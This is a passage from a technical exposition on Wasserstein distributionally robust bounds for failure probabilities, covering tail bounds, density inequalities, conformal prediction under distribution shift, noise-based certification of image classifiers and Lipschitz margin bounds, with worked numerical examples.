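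If every demand instead increases by 1%, the distribution stays exponential with mean 1.01, and W1 is again exactly 0.01. The failure rate, however, rises only to 1.15 in a million.

| Radius δ | Worst-case failures per million | Failures per million if the mean rises by δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,570 | 1.15 |
| 0.001 | 226 | 1.01 |
| 0.0001 | 38 | 1.00 |
| 0.00001 | 8.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.000001 | 2.7 | 1.00 |

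Even a radius of a millionth of the mean allows the failure rate to nearly triple.

The tested failure rate hardly affects the worst case here. Demand cannot be negative, so D is 13.8, and the floor δ/D for δ = 0.01 is 724 in a million. Raising the capacity to 100 would reduce the failure rate under P to about 4 × 10^−44, but the worst case would still be 111 in a million. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, prove the corresponding result for heavy-tailed distributions, whose probability of exceeding x falls only as a power of x. If the tail under P falls faster than 1/x, the worst-case probability of exceeding x approaches δ/x as x grows, whatever that power is.

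Under P, the top fraction ε of demands starts at ln(1/ε) and averages ln(1/ε) + 1. For small ε, the supplier therefore needs a capacity of about δ/ε + ln(1/ε) + 1 to meet the average-distance condition, compared with ln(1/ε) if P is correct.

| Tolerated failure rate | Capacity needed under P | Capacity needed for every Q within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 17.9 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 110 |
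| One in a million | 13.8 | 10,015 |

A supplier who trusts P adds 0.7 units of capacity to halve the failure rate from one in a million, while one who guards against every distribution in the Wasserstein ball adds 10,000. Deo and Murthy prove that, for a wide class of provisioning problems, requiring a guarantee over a Wasserstein ball makes the cost of very high reliability exponentially larger than it is under the nominal distribution.

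### Is the first-order ball too pessimistic?

Researchers disagree about whether a guarantee should cover shifts like the opponent's. Critics object that a limit on average movement lets a few inputs move very far. *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Byeon, 2025) studies decisions such as where to build facilities, which are made before demand is known and lead to further costs once it is known. When the uncertain quantities have no upper limit, the worst case for the expected cost may follow the earlier construction for convex losses, with an ever smaller share of the probability moving ever further. Byeon calls this distribution pathological, partly because the best decision at every finite radius is the one that ignores the possibility of a shift, as with the shopkeeper's order.

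That problem does not affect failure probabilities. An opponent who wants failures gains nothing by moving an input past the edge of F, so the distance each input moves is limited. But the opponent can still concentrate the whole budget on a few inputs, which made the supplier's failure rate more than a thousand times worse.

Shen, Su and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* that the Wasserstein distance limits how far probability moves but not how much a small probability grows in relative terms. In their example, a power system has to meet a demand of 1, 1.5, 2 or 4 units, with probabilities of 35%, 34%, 30% and 1%. The demand of 4 represents an extreme event such as a long period without wind. With δ = 0.15, the worst case moves 0.075 of probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4, which uses 0.075 × 2 = 0.15. The extreme event becomes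 8.5 times as likely, and the planner buys 1.5 units of extra capacity, the most the example allows, instead of 0.5. In a version without the extreme event, the highest demand becomes only 1.9 times as likely.

Shen and colleagues' remedy adds a Kullback–Leibler term to the distance, which penalises such relative growth. With most of the weight on that term, the extreme event's worst-case probability falls from 8.5% to 4.8%. But the remedy excludes every event missing from the planner's record, since the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for those. It also assumes that the record gives roughly the right frequency for extreme events. Shen and colleagues describe the 8.5% figure as unrealistic, but their example contains no evidence about how often such an event will happen in future. Their introduction cites the California heat storm of 2020 and the Texas winter storm of 2021 as the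 kind of event planners have neglected.

The defenders argue from who or what causes the shift. Ho-Nguyen and Wright choose the Wasserstein ball for classification because it contains the small, deliberate changes an attacker makes to individual inputs. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) treats the ball as the set of moves available to an adversarial environment, which chooses the distribution of the disturbances at each step. The paper cites as an advantage that the ball contains more of the relevant distributions than many divergences allow. In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023) also let an adversary replace a small share of the data arbitrarily, in addition to moving the rest by a limited amount. On a bounded input space, the first-order ball already allows a version of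 this, since an adversary can replace a share δ/D of the inputs arbitrarily.

Such a shift can happen without an attacker. Suppose the supplier takes on a new customer who accounts for one demand in 100,000. The new customer's demands differ from ordinary ones by 20 units on average and exceed the capacity one time in five. This adds two failures per million demands, which triples the failure rate, while W1 between the old and new distributions is at most 20/100,000 = 0.0002, a fiftieth of the radius in the example.

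Defenders of the worst-case guarantee therefore have the stronger case at a target failure probability of one in a million, unless the engineer knows more about the shift. Critics have shown that the worst case is burdensome to guard against and often unlike a gradual drift, but they have not shown that rare, large changes are absent. A guarantee at that level must in effect cover every group that makes up a millionth of the inputs. A Wasserstein ball chosen with moderate shifts in mind, as in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026), also includes extreme changes to a few inputs.

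### Knowledge that justifies a smaller set

Kuhn and colleagues note that sets of distributions defined by a few moments always include implausible ones, which ample data can rule out. A Wasserstein ball can also include implausible distributions, but data are scarce where rare failures occur. Ruling them out therefore usually requires knowledge from another source, and that knowledge is useful only to the extent that it constrains the tail.

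The strongest kind concerns how the shift happens. If the supplier's meters can have drifted by at most 0.01 each and nothing else has changed, the failure rate is at most 1.01 in a million, because only demands within 0.01 of the capacity can cross it. Other sets of distributions limit how much more likely any event can become. A factor of two gives at most 2 failures per million, but such a limit needs a reason why no new kind of input will appear. Others use a higher-order Wasserstein distance, which for order 2 lowers the floor from δ/D to (δ/D)².

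Knowing the moments gives the supplier only limited protection. The opponent's Q raises the average squared demand from 2 to 2.21, while the general 1% rise brings it only to 2.04. A supplier who could be sure that the average square stays below 2.04 could therefore exclude the opponent's Q. But an opponent who respects both limits can still raise the most extreme 350 demands in a million up to the capacity, which keeps the average square just below 2.04 and makes the failure rate 350 times the nominal one.

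Knowing the tail itself helps far more. Deo and Murthy show that if a planner knows the distribution of each uncertain quantity but not how the quantities depend on one another, planning for the worst dependence raises the cost by at most a constant factor, however strict the target. The reason is easiest to see for a supplier with 50 separate depots, where the probability that at least one runs short is at most the sum of the 50 individual probabilities, however strongly the demands move together. To use this result, the planner must still know each tail far beyond the observed data.

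Learning who the new users are can be easier. Suppose the supplier knows that the only change is the new customer, who accounts for at most one demand in 100,000. If 300 independent demands from that customer all stay below the capacity, the customer's failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, so the customer adds at most 0.1 failures per million demands to the overall rate. This small test is enough because the supplier already knows how small the customer's share is. The argument fails if another new group has gone unnoticed.

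## Bounded density near the boundary, and added noise

The failure probability can rise steeply under a small shift only if many inputs lie close to F. One remedy is to assume that P puts little probability near the edge of F, so that short moves can carry few inputs into F. Another is to add random noise to every input, which makes the chance of failure rise gradually as an input approaches F. Each gives a finite bound even though the failure indicator has no Lipschitz constant.

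### An inequality for bounded densities

Suppose that an input is a single number and that the model fails when this number is at or below a threshold t. The failure probability under P is then the value of P's cumulative distribution function at t. Suppose also that P has a density of at most C, so that no interval of length s holds more than C × s of the probability. Then for every Q and every threshold t,

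|Q(x ≤ t) − P(x ≤ t)| ≤ √(2 × C × W1(P, Q)).

Ross (2011), in *Fundamentals of Stein's method*, proves this with a ramp that equals 1 up to t and falls to 0 at t + s:

1. The ramp lies on or above the failure indicator, so Q(x ≤ t) is at most the average of the ramp under Q.
2. The ramp has slope 1/s, so by the Lipschitz bound its average under Q is at most its average under P plus W1/s.
3. Under P, the ramp exceeds the indicator only between t and t + s. The excess is a triangle of area s/2, and the density is at most C, so the average of the ramp under P is at most P(x ≤ t) + Cs/2.
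4. The failure probability therefore rises by at most W1/s + Cs/2. This is smallest at s = √(2 × W1/C), where the two terms are equal and add up to √(2 × C × W1).

A ramp that falls from 1 at t − s to 0 at t limits how much the failure probability can decrease in the same way. Only one of the two distributions needs a density, so Q may assign positive probability to single points.

In the uniform example, C = 1 and δ = 0.005, so the inequality gives √0.01 = 0.10, which is exactly the worst case. For the pedestrian detector, with test visibility uniform over 200 metres, C is 0.005 per metre, and δ = 1 metre again gives 0.10.

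Ross needed the inequality for Stein's method, a technique for proving that one distribution is close to another, such as the normal. The method is easier to apply with W1 than with the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest difference between two cumulative distribution functions. Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, note that converting a W1 bound into a Kolmogorov bound with this inequality typically gives a worse rate than the true one. For a standardised sum of N independent variables, both distances to the normal shrink as N^(−1/2), but the inequality gives only N^(−1/4) for the Kolmogorov distance. With N = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

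The inequality is pessimistic here because it allows for a Q that concentrates probability right at the threshold. Such sums do not do this, and ordinary drift rarely does. If haze lowers visibility by one metre on every drive, the detector's failure rate rises by 0.5 percentage points, not 10.

### Applying it to a score

Most models take inputs with many dimensions, but the inequality still applies if failure depends on a score g, with failure when g is 0 or less. Let g have Lipschitz constant L. Any plan that moves the inputs by δ on average moves their scores by at most Lδ on average, so W1 between the two distributions of scores is at most Lδ. If the score has density at most C under P, the failure probability changes by at most

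√(2 × C × L × δ).

Rescaling the score does not change this bound, because doubling g doubles L and halves C. The detector's score (x − 50)/10 has L = 0.1 per metre and is uniform between 0 and 20, so C = 0.05 and the product LC is 0.005 per metre, as before.

The upper bound needs the density limit only between the threshold and the end of the ramp. For the power supplier of the previous section, the density of demand is at most 1 everywhere, which gives a useless bound of 14% on the failure probability at δ = 0.01. But within 5 units below the capacity, the density is at most 0.000148. A ramp 5 units wide then gives a bound of 0.01/5 + 0.000148 × 5/2, or about 2,370 failures in a million, compared with the true worst case of 1,570.

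An engineer cannot prove a limit on the density from a test set, because a finite sample has no density and any histogram depends on the width of its bars. When enough test inputs fall within the ramp, the engineer can average the ramp directly, as in the earlier section on surrogate losses, without assuming a density limit. The assumption helps at very small radii, where too few inputs fall within the ramp. In the uniform example with δ = 5 × 10^−9, the best ramp is 0.0001 wide, so only about one of 10,000 test inputs falls within it.

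The attacks on image classifiers allow a rough check. Wang's CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 7.6% of unmodified images, and about another 25% lie within 8/255 of failure, an average density of 8 per unit of distance. If this density continued further out, an average shift of 8/255 could raise the failure rate by √(2 × 8 × 0.031), or 71 percentage points, to about 78%. The attack reached 76%. For a shift a tenth as large, the same assumption gives a bound of 30%, compared with 43% from the bound that used only the share of images within 8/255.

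Many systems have several limits at once, such as a power grid with a maximum load on each of 1,000 lines. Gaunt and Li extend the inequality to several dimensions, where the Kolmogorov distance compares the probabilities that every coordinate stays below its own threshold. Their general theorem does not specify its constants. *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances* (2026) supplies them. For normally distributed loads, it uses an inequality by Fedor Nazarov, which implies that the largest excess of any load over its limit has a density of at most (√(2 ln d) + 2)/σ, where d is the number of limits and σ is the smallest standard deviation among the loads. For 1,000 lines this is 5.7/σ. With δ = 0.005σ, the ramp argument then shows that the probability of an overload rises by at most 24 percentage points, compared with 6 for a single line. The bound holds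 however the loads depend on one another.

### Why the square root stays

Let c be the density of the distance to failure at the edge of F. The calculation for the uniform example, with c in place of 1, gives a worst-case rise in failure probability of about √(2cδ) for small δ. If c is positive, the worst-case failure probability still has infinite slope at δ = 0, however small the bound on the density.

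The exponent changes only if the density at the boundary is infinite or zero. In the table, x is the distance to failure, which lies between 0 and 1.

| Density of the distance to failure | Worst case, small δ | δ = 0.005 | δ = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(2√x), infinite at the edge | (3δ)^(1/3) | 24.7% | 5.3% |
| 1 everywhere | (2δ)^(1/2) | 10% | 1% |
| 2x, zero at the edge | (1.5δ)^(2/3) | 3.8% | 0.18% |
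| 0 up to x = 0.1, constant beyond | about 10δ | 4.2% | 0.05% |

Only the last row, where no input lies within 0.1 of failure, becomes proportional to δ. Gaunt and Li prove upper bounds for densities that grow without limit near some points, and for the first row their exponent is also one third. They expected the exponents in their bounds for bounded densities to be the best possible but had no example to confirm it. The uniform distribution is such an example for W1.

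We can also fix the probability and compute how far the threshold can move. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity*, develop methods for computing the worst case of quantiles and many other risk measures. For the uniform distribution on 0 to 1, the median can rise by up to √(2δ) under the order-1 Wasserstein distance, so the square root and its constant are both exact there too. Under the order-2 distance, the maximum rise is (3δ²)^(1/3). At δ = 0.005 this is 0.042 instead of 0.10, because the order-2 distance weights long moves more heavily.

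### A penalty on density, and a smaller radius

Carrying the calculation one step further gives the worst-case failure probability for small δ as

P(F) + √(2cδ) + c′δ/(3c),

where c′ is the rate at which the density changes with distance from the edge. For a density of 0.5 + x on 0 to 1, the two added terms are 7.07% and 0.33% at δ = 0.005, a total of 7.40%, and the exact value is 7.38%. For a Lipschitz loss the penalty is Lδ and depends on how steep the loss is. Here it depends on how many safe inputs lie at the boundary, so training against it pushes the boundary into regions where data are scarce.

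The different penalty also changes the radius needed to account for sampling error. For continuous losses, *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that with n samples, a radius proportional to 1/√n is enough for the worst-case loss over the ball to be at least the true expected loss for all models at once, up to a remainder of order about 1/n. In many dimensions, this radius is far smaller than the one needed for the ball to contain the true distribution.

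For the failure indicator, a radius of 1/√n is larger than necessary. With n = 10,000 and c = 1, this radius is 0.01 and adds √0.02, or about 14 percentage points, to the failure rate, while the sampling error of a measured rate is about 1 point. A radius of 1/n = 0.0001 adds 1.4 points. If the density falls to zero at the boundary, as in the third row of the table, matching the penalty to the sampling error gives a radius of order n^(−3/4). The 1/√n rule applies again only when there is a gap around the boundary. This matching gives the right order of magnitude but is not a proof. It also leaves out any change of conditions, which needs its own radius.

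### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single prediction into a set of answers that misses the truth at a chosen rate. Suppose a model predicts travel times. An engineer records the size of its error on each of n examples it did not train on, called the calibration data, and finds the value τ that about 90% of the errors stay below. The prediction set for a new trip contains every time within τ of the prediction. If new trips come from the same distribution as the calibration data, the set contains the true time with probability between 90% and 90% + 1/(n + 1).

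This guarantee can fail under a shift. A miss occurs when the error exceeds the threshold τ, so the density inequality applies to the distribution of errors. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines the coverage gap as the difference between coverage on the calibration data and coverage in use, and bounds it by √(2 × C × W1), where W1 is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of errors.

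For example, suppose errors have an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes. Then C is 0.1 per minute and τ is 23 minutes. If the mean rises to 10.5 minutes, W1 is 0.5 and the inequality allows the miss rate to rise by 32 percentage points. The miss rate actually rises from 10% to 11.2%. The worst shift with the same W1 raises it to 21.6%, by moving errors from just below 23 minutes to just above. The inequality's limit is higher still because it uses the maximum density, which is ten times the density at τ.

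Xu and colleagues use the bound mainly as a training objective. They split W1 into a part due to new inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and answers. To reduce the first part, they weight each calibration example by how much more often its input occurs in use than in calibration. To reduce the second, they add it as a penalty in training. The target is an unknown mixture of the distributions in the training data. On six data sets, from fields that include traffic and epidemic forecasting, and for chosen miss rates from 10% to 90%, the method reduced the average coverage gap to 3.2%. Its prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a method that guards against the worst case. The 3.2% gap was measured, and the inequality would guarantee it only if C × W1 were at most 0.0005.

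In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) obtain a bound without a square root by averaging the coverage gap over all chosen miss rates from 0 to 1. This total coverage gap is at most C × W1, or 5 percentage points in the travel example, where the actual average gap is 1.2 points. Averaging over miss rates amounts to averaging over thresholds, which turns the jump into a gradual rise with slope at most C. But a user chooses a single miss rate, and the gap there can be much larger than the average. When the errors are uniform between 0 and 10 minutes and W1 is 0.5, the gap at the chosen rate can be 32 points even if the total gap is 5 points.

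Their second bound needs no true labels from the new distribution. A classifier computes an error score for every possible label, so the score of the true label must lie between the lowest and the highest of these. The distributions of these two extremes therefore bound the unknown distribution of true-label scores. Correia and Louizos choose weights for the calibration examples that minimise the resulting bound. They tested the method on an artificial regression task, on ImageNet-C (photographs with added defects such as noise or fog) and on iWildCam (wildlife pictures from automatic cameras). They acknowledge that the bounds can be loose, but report that the learned weights reduce the coverage gap in practice. Replacing the extremes with the scores of randomly drawn labels gives tighter limits, which held in most of their tests but are not guaranteed to hold.

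A prediction set can have the right miss rate overall and still miss far too often for certain inputs. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the square-root inequality to each input separately and then averages over the inputs in use. It uses √W ≤ W + 1/4 to replace the average of √W with a multiple of W1 between the full distributions, so its final bound stays above zero even when nothing has shifted. With C = 0.1 and errors measured as above, the bound is then 11 percentage points. The average of √W is also at most the square root of the average of W, and using this inequality instead gives a bound that vanishes with the shift.

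Their method trains an invertible neural network to map new data onto the calibration distribution, builds a prediction set there, and maps the set back. The guarantee for each input holds if the mapping is exact, but a trained network's mapping is only approximate. On nine data sets, including sales, traffic, medical and epidemic data, the method consistently made coverage for individual inputs more reliable under shift.

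### Adding noise to the inputs

Randomising the input instead of the threshold smooths the jump for any failure set. Suppose that the system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of every input, in testing and in use, and runs the model on the result. Write p(x) for the probability that the noisy version of x lands in F. Now compare two inputs x and y at distance r:

1. The noisy versions of x and y follow two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, centred a distance r apart. The difference p(y) − p(x) is the difference between the probabilities they assign to F.
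2. This difference is largest when F consists of all the points closer to y than to x, because those are the points where the second density is higher.
3. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The Gaussian around y gives this region a probability of Φ(r/2σ), and the one around x gives it 1 − Φ(r/2σ). The difference is 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1.
4. As a function of r, this difference is steepest at r = 0, where its slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ.

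So p has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4/σ, however irregular F is and however many dimensions the input has. The Lipschitz bound with p as the loss gives

failure rate of the noisy system under Q ≤ its failure rate under P + 0.4 × δ/σ.

In the uniform example, the system without noise has a failure rate of 0 in testing and a worst case of 10% at δ = 0.005. With noise of σ = 0.1, inputs near 0 sometimes fail even under P, and the average failure rate is 0.4 × 0.1, or about 4%. The shift can add at most 0.4 × 0.005/0.1, or 2%, so the noisy system fails on at most about 6% of inputs under any Q within the radius. The exact worst case is 5.9%. This is lower than the 10% without noise because an input moved just to the edge of F now fails only half the time.

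| Noise σ | Failure rate before the shift | Most the shift can add | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 20% | 20.4% |
| 0.05 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.07 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |

The bound is smallest at σ = √δ, about 0.07, where it equals 0.8 × √δ. So when the engineer tunes the noise to the radius, the bound again scales with √δ, although the constant is smaller than the 1.4 of the system without noise. At a fixed σ, the shift's contribution is proportional to δ, but the failure probability that the noise adds before the shift remains when δ is zero.

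### Certified accuracy of image classifiers

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) gave an early certificate of this kind for neural networks. Earlier bounds required a Lipschitz constant for the network, which becomes extremely large for deep networks. Kumar and colleagues randomise the input instead and need no assumption about the model. Their theorem states that, for any type of noise, if the noise distributions around two inputs at distance r differ by at most ψ(r) in total variation distance, and ψ is concave, then a shift within radius δ changes the accuracy by at most ψ(δ). The proof applies ψ to each pair in the optimal transport plan and uses concavity to bound the average of ψ by ψ of the average distance. For Gaussian noise, ψ is the function in step 3 above.

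The theorem allows distances other than the one between pixel values. Its first application is to colour shifts, which multiply an image's red, green and blue values by three factors and then rescale the image so that its largest value is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the vector of base-2 logarithms of the factors that turn one into the other, or infinite if no colour shift connects them. An image and a tinted copy can therefore be close even if every pixel differs. The system applies a random colour shift to each image before classifying it.

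Kumar and colleagues trained ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10 with various amounts of such noise and computed certificates from 100,000 samples, with 99.9% confidence, in about 25 seconds. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was often higher than the accuracy that a network trained without noise achieved under random shifts of the same size. Some kinds of noise remove the effect of the shift. When the system picks one colour channel at random, the certified accuracy is 87.1% for colour shifts of any size, because rescaling a single channel to a maximum of 1 cancels any scaling factor. The certificate for hue rotations also does not depend on the radius. In these cases the engineer knows the form of the shift and can make the system insensitive to it. The certificate does not cover other shifts, such as fog, and Kumar and colleagues list weather among the harder cases left for future work.

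They also certified accuracy against deliberate attacks, using Gaussian noise on the pixels and Euclidean distance. They then attacked a network without noise, changing only the images that a small move would cause it to misclassify, which is close to the nearest-first strategy. The noisy system's certified accuracy was well above the undefended network's accuracy under this attack.

A third application is to "unlearnable" data, photographs that their owner has altered slightly so that a model trained on them does badly on ordinary photographs. If the changes are small on average, W1 between the altered and ordinary photographs is small. A noisy classifier that does well on the altered photographs must then do nearly as well on ordinary ones, so small changes cannot protect the photographs from someone who trains with noise. In the experiment, the two accuracies stayed close even when the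 changes were large, but Kumar and colleagues note that overall accuracy fell substantially.

### What the noise costs

Adding Gaussian noise of scale 0.25 to every pixel moves a CIFAR image by about 13.9 in Euclidean distance, as far as fading a typical photograph to grey. The resulting guarantee covers a much smaller average shift. At the common radius of 36/255, or 0.14, it still allows accuracy to fall by 22 percentage points. Reducing this to 1 point would take noise of scale 5.6 on pixel values that range from 0 to 1, which would leave little of the picture for the model to recognise.

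The guarantee is also for a randomised system, which can give the same image different answers on different runs. Randomised smoothing, the usual method for certifying single inputs, removes most of this randomness by running the model on many noisy copies of the input and returning the most common answer. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of certifiable networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), heavy computation and certificates that hold only with a certain probability strongly limit the use of smoothing. The system of Kumar and colleagues runs the model once per input.

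Voting also brings back the jump, because the most common answer is either right or wrong. With enough votes in the uniform example, an input fails exactly when it is at or below 0. The failure rate before the shift falls from 4% to zero, but the worst case returns to 10%. In general, a wrong vote means that at least half of the noisy copies fail, so voting fails at most twice as often as using a single copy. In the example, this gives a valid but weaker bound of 12%.

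Under either remedy, the allowance for the shift does not shrink as the tested failure rate falls. Even if the noisy system never failed in testing, the bound would be 0.4 × δ/σ, so certifying a failure rate of one in a million would require a noise scale σ 400,000 times the average shift δ. For the small images at a radius of 36/255, σ would be about 56,000. The density inequality likewise adds √(2CLδ) whatever the tested rate.

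## Margins of a Lipschitz score

The best ramp gives the exact worst-case failure probability, but computing it requires every test input's distance to failure. For a neural network, it is hard even to check whether that distance exceeds a given radius. Brau and colleagues recall a proof that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method solves it quickly for every large network. One run of the network produces a score, and if the score's Lipschitz constant is known, the score gives a lower limit on the distance. This limit is safe to use because underestimating distances can only raise the ramp bound.

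### From a score to a distance

Suppose the model fails exactly when its score g is 0 or less, and g has Lipschitz constant L. Take an input x with a positive score and any failing input y. Since g(y) is at most 0,

g(x) ≤ g(x) − g(y) ≤ L × d(x, y).

The distance from x to y is therefore at least g(x)/L. This holds for every failing y, so

d_F(x) ≥ max(g(x), 0)/L.

The pedestrian detector's score is (x − 50)/10, which has L = 0.1 per metre. At a visibility of 90 metres the score is 4, so the distance to failure is at least 4/0.1 = 40 metres. This bound is exact because the score decreases at the maximum rate L all the way to the edge of F. If the engineer capped the score at 2, every visibility above 70 metres would score 2, and the lower bound at 90 metres would be only 20 metres.

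Here the margin is the score g. Ho-Nguyen and Wright use "margin" to mean the distance to misclassification, so g/L is a lower bound on the margin in their sense.

### The margin bound

Choose any margin γ above 0. The section on surrogate losses bounded the failure probability under Q by the share of test inputs within a distance w of F, plus δ/w. An input with a score of at least γ is at least γ/L from F, so setting w = γ/L gives

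Q(F) ≤ P(g < γ) + Lδ/γ.

The ramp gives a sharper version. As a function of the score, it equals 1 where g ≤ 0 and falls in a straight line to 0 at g = γ, so its Lipschitz constant in the input is L/γ. The Lipschitz bound then gives

Q(F) ≤ E_P[ramp] + Lδ/γ.

Both versions have the same transport term Lδ/γ. The ramp version counts a test input with a score just below γ as a small fraction of a failure, while the simple version counts it as a full failure.

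Suppose an engineer runs 10,000 test inputs through a model with L = 1 and assumes δ = 0.001. Two inputs fail and 30 have a margin below 0.5. At γ = 0.5, the bound on the failure probability is 0.3% + 0.001/0.5 = 0.5%. The table repeats the calculation for other margins. The ramp column assumes the test margins are evenly spread between the listed values.

| γ | Test inputs with margin below γ | Their share | Lδ/γ | Margin bound | Ramp version |
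|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.06% | 1.00% | 1.06% | 1.04% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 0.11% | 0.50% | 0.61% | 0.56% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.30% | 0.20% | 0.50% | 0.35% |
| 1 | 80 | 0.80% | 0.10% | 0.90% | 0.45% |
| 2 | 400 | 4.00% | 0.05% | 4.05% | 1.42% |

Choosing γ involves the same trade-off as choosing the slope of the ramp. With a radius ten times smaller, the best margin in the table falls to 0.1 or 0.2 and the bound falls to 0.16%, about a third of its former value, because the bound has the same square-root dependence on the radius as in the density inequality.

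The floor δ/D on every valid bound applies here too, so if the model fails anywhere, no choice of γ gives a bound below 18 in a million for the small colour images at δ = 0.001.

### Sampling error

The 0.3% was measured on a sample, so the true share under P may be higher. Hoeffding's inequality would add 1.2 percentage points, because its simple form adds the same amount however rare small margins are. An exact binomial calculation is much tighter. If 30 of 10,000 fresh inputs have a margin below 0.5, the true share is below 0.41% with 95% confidence, and the bound rises from 0.50% to 0.61%. A version of Hoeffding's inequality designed for averages near 0 raises the ramp's bound from 0.35% to 0.46%.

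These figures assume that the engineer fixed γ before seeing the test results. An engineer who wants to pick the best of the five rows can instead require 99% confidence in each, which gives 95% confidence in all five together. The allowance for the share at γ = 0.5 then becomes 0.45%, and the margin bound becomes 0.65%.

The count is valid only for inputs that played no part in training. Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, prove a bound of the same shape for training data, where the question is how much worse a classifier does on new inputs from the same distribution. Their error bound adds three terms:

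- the share of training examples with margin at most γ
- the margin's Lipschitz constant divided by γ, times the average W1 between two independent samples of the same class
- an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples

The W1 in this theorem measures how much two samples from one source differ by chance. It does not account for a change of conditions, which would need a separate δ.

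### What a score leaves out

The best ramp bound over all γ equals the worst-case failure probability when an opponent moves the scores directly, by Lδ on average. A model whose inputs lie on a line, with score g at position g/L, would have exactly this worst case, so the test scores, L and δ alone are not enough to prove a tighter bound.

In the real input space the opponent may do less harm, because there may be no move that lowers the score at the full rate L. Huang, Li and Mao (2025), in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, establish when the two worst cases agree for every nominal distribution and every radius. The condition is that from every input, and for every length, some move of that length lowers the score by L times the length. They state the result for worst-case quantiles, which carry the same information as worst-case failure probabilities. A linear score meets the condition,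 and so does the minimum of several linear scores whose weight vectors have equal norm. One example of such a minimum is a power grid's remaining capacity on its most heavily loaded line, once each line's capacity is suitably rescaled.

The condition for a tight bound is stricter in classification. A move that lowers the score for one class raises it for the other, so the function must be able to change at the full rate in both directions. Huang and colleagues show that only linear functions can do this under Euclidean distance. So for any nonlinear two-class network, the score bound exceeds the true worst case for some P and some δ.

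The gap can still be small near the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, two-class networks designed so that the gradient of the score has norm exactly 1. Near the boundary, the score equals the signed distance to the boundary.

### Class scores and the factor √2

A classifier's margin at an input is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review the standard result that if the list of logits has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance, the margin's constant can be as large as √2 × L. The factor of √2 arises as it did for the cross-entropy, because the margin shrinks fastest when the correct logit falls by as much as a rival logit rises. If an input moves a distance r and these two logits each change by Lr/√2, the list of logits moves a distance Lr and the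 margin shrinks by √2 × Lr.

An input with margin M therefore keeps its class until it has moved at least M/(√2 × L). *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that the factor of √2 cannot be improved in general, because the correct logit can fall by half the margin while a competing logit rises by the other half.

If L = 1 in the worked example is the Lipschitz constant of the logit vector, the transport term at γ = 0.5 grows by a factor of √2, from 0.2% to 0.28%, and the bound rises from 0.50% to 0.58%. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) uses a factor of 2 instead, which is also valid and would give a bound of 0.70%. The factor depends on how the distance between logit vectors is measured. It is 1 for the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, and 2 for the largest coordinate change, since both logits can then change by the full amount at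 once.

Bounding the slope of the gap directly can give a smaller bound than √2 × L. For example, adding the same steep function to every logit makes L large but leaves every gap unchanged. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) therefore bounds the slope of the difference between two logits, which it calls the cross-Lipschitz constant.

The correct label is unknown in deployment, so the gap between the two highest logits shows only that the prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that a confidently wrong prediction is also certified as stable. The margin bound avoids this problem under P, where the engineer knows the labels and counts each wrong answer as a margin of 0 or less. Under Q, it relies on the earlier assumption that an input keeps its label when it moves.

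### Large margins that disappear

Multiplying g by ten multiplies every margin and L by ten, so g/L stays the same. The margin bound also stays the same if γ grows tenfold. A Lyapunov function is a score of a physical system's state that keeps falling as a controller brings the system towards rest. Multiplying it by a positive constant preserves its guarantee, so in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) choose in advance its Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of states.

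Multiplying all the logits of a correctly classified input by ten makes its logit margin ten times larger and lowers its cross-entropy, but the input is no further from failure. For this reason, *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) warns that training for larger logit margins need not enlarge the margin in the input space.

The average margin is also a poor guide, since the misranking theorem of Le and colleagues covers the margin used as a loss. The margin bound depends on the share of inputs with small margins, which can be high even when the average margin is large.

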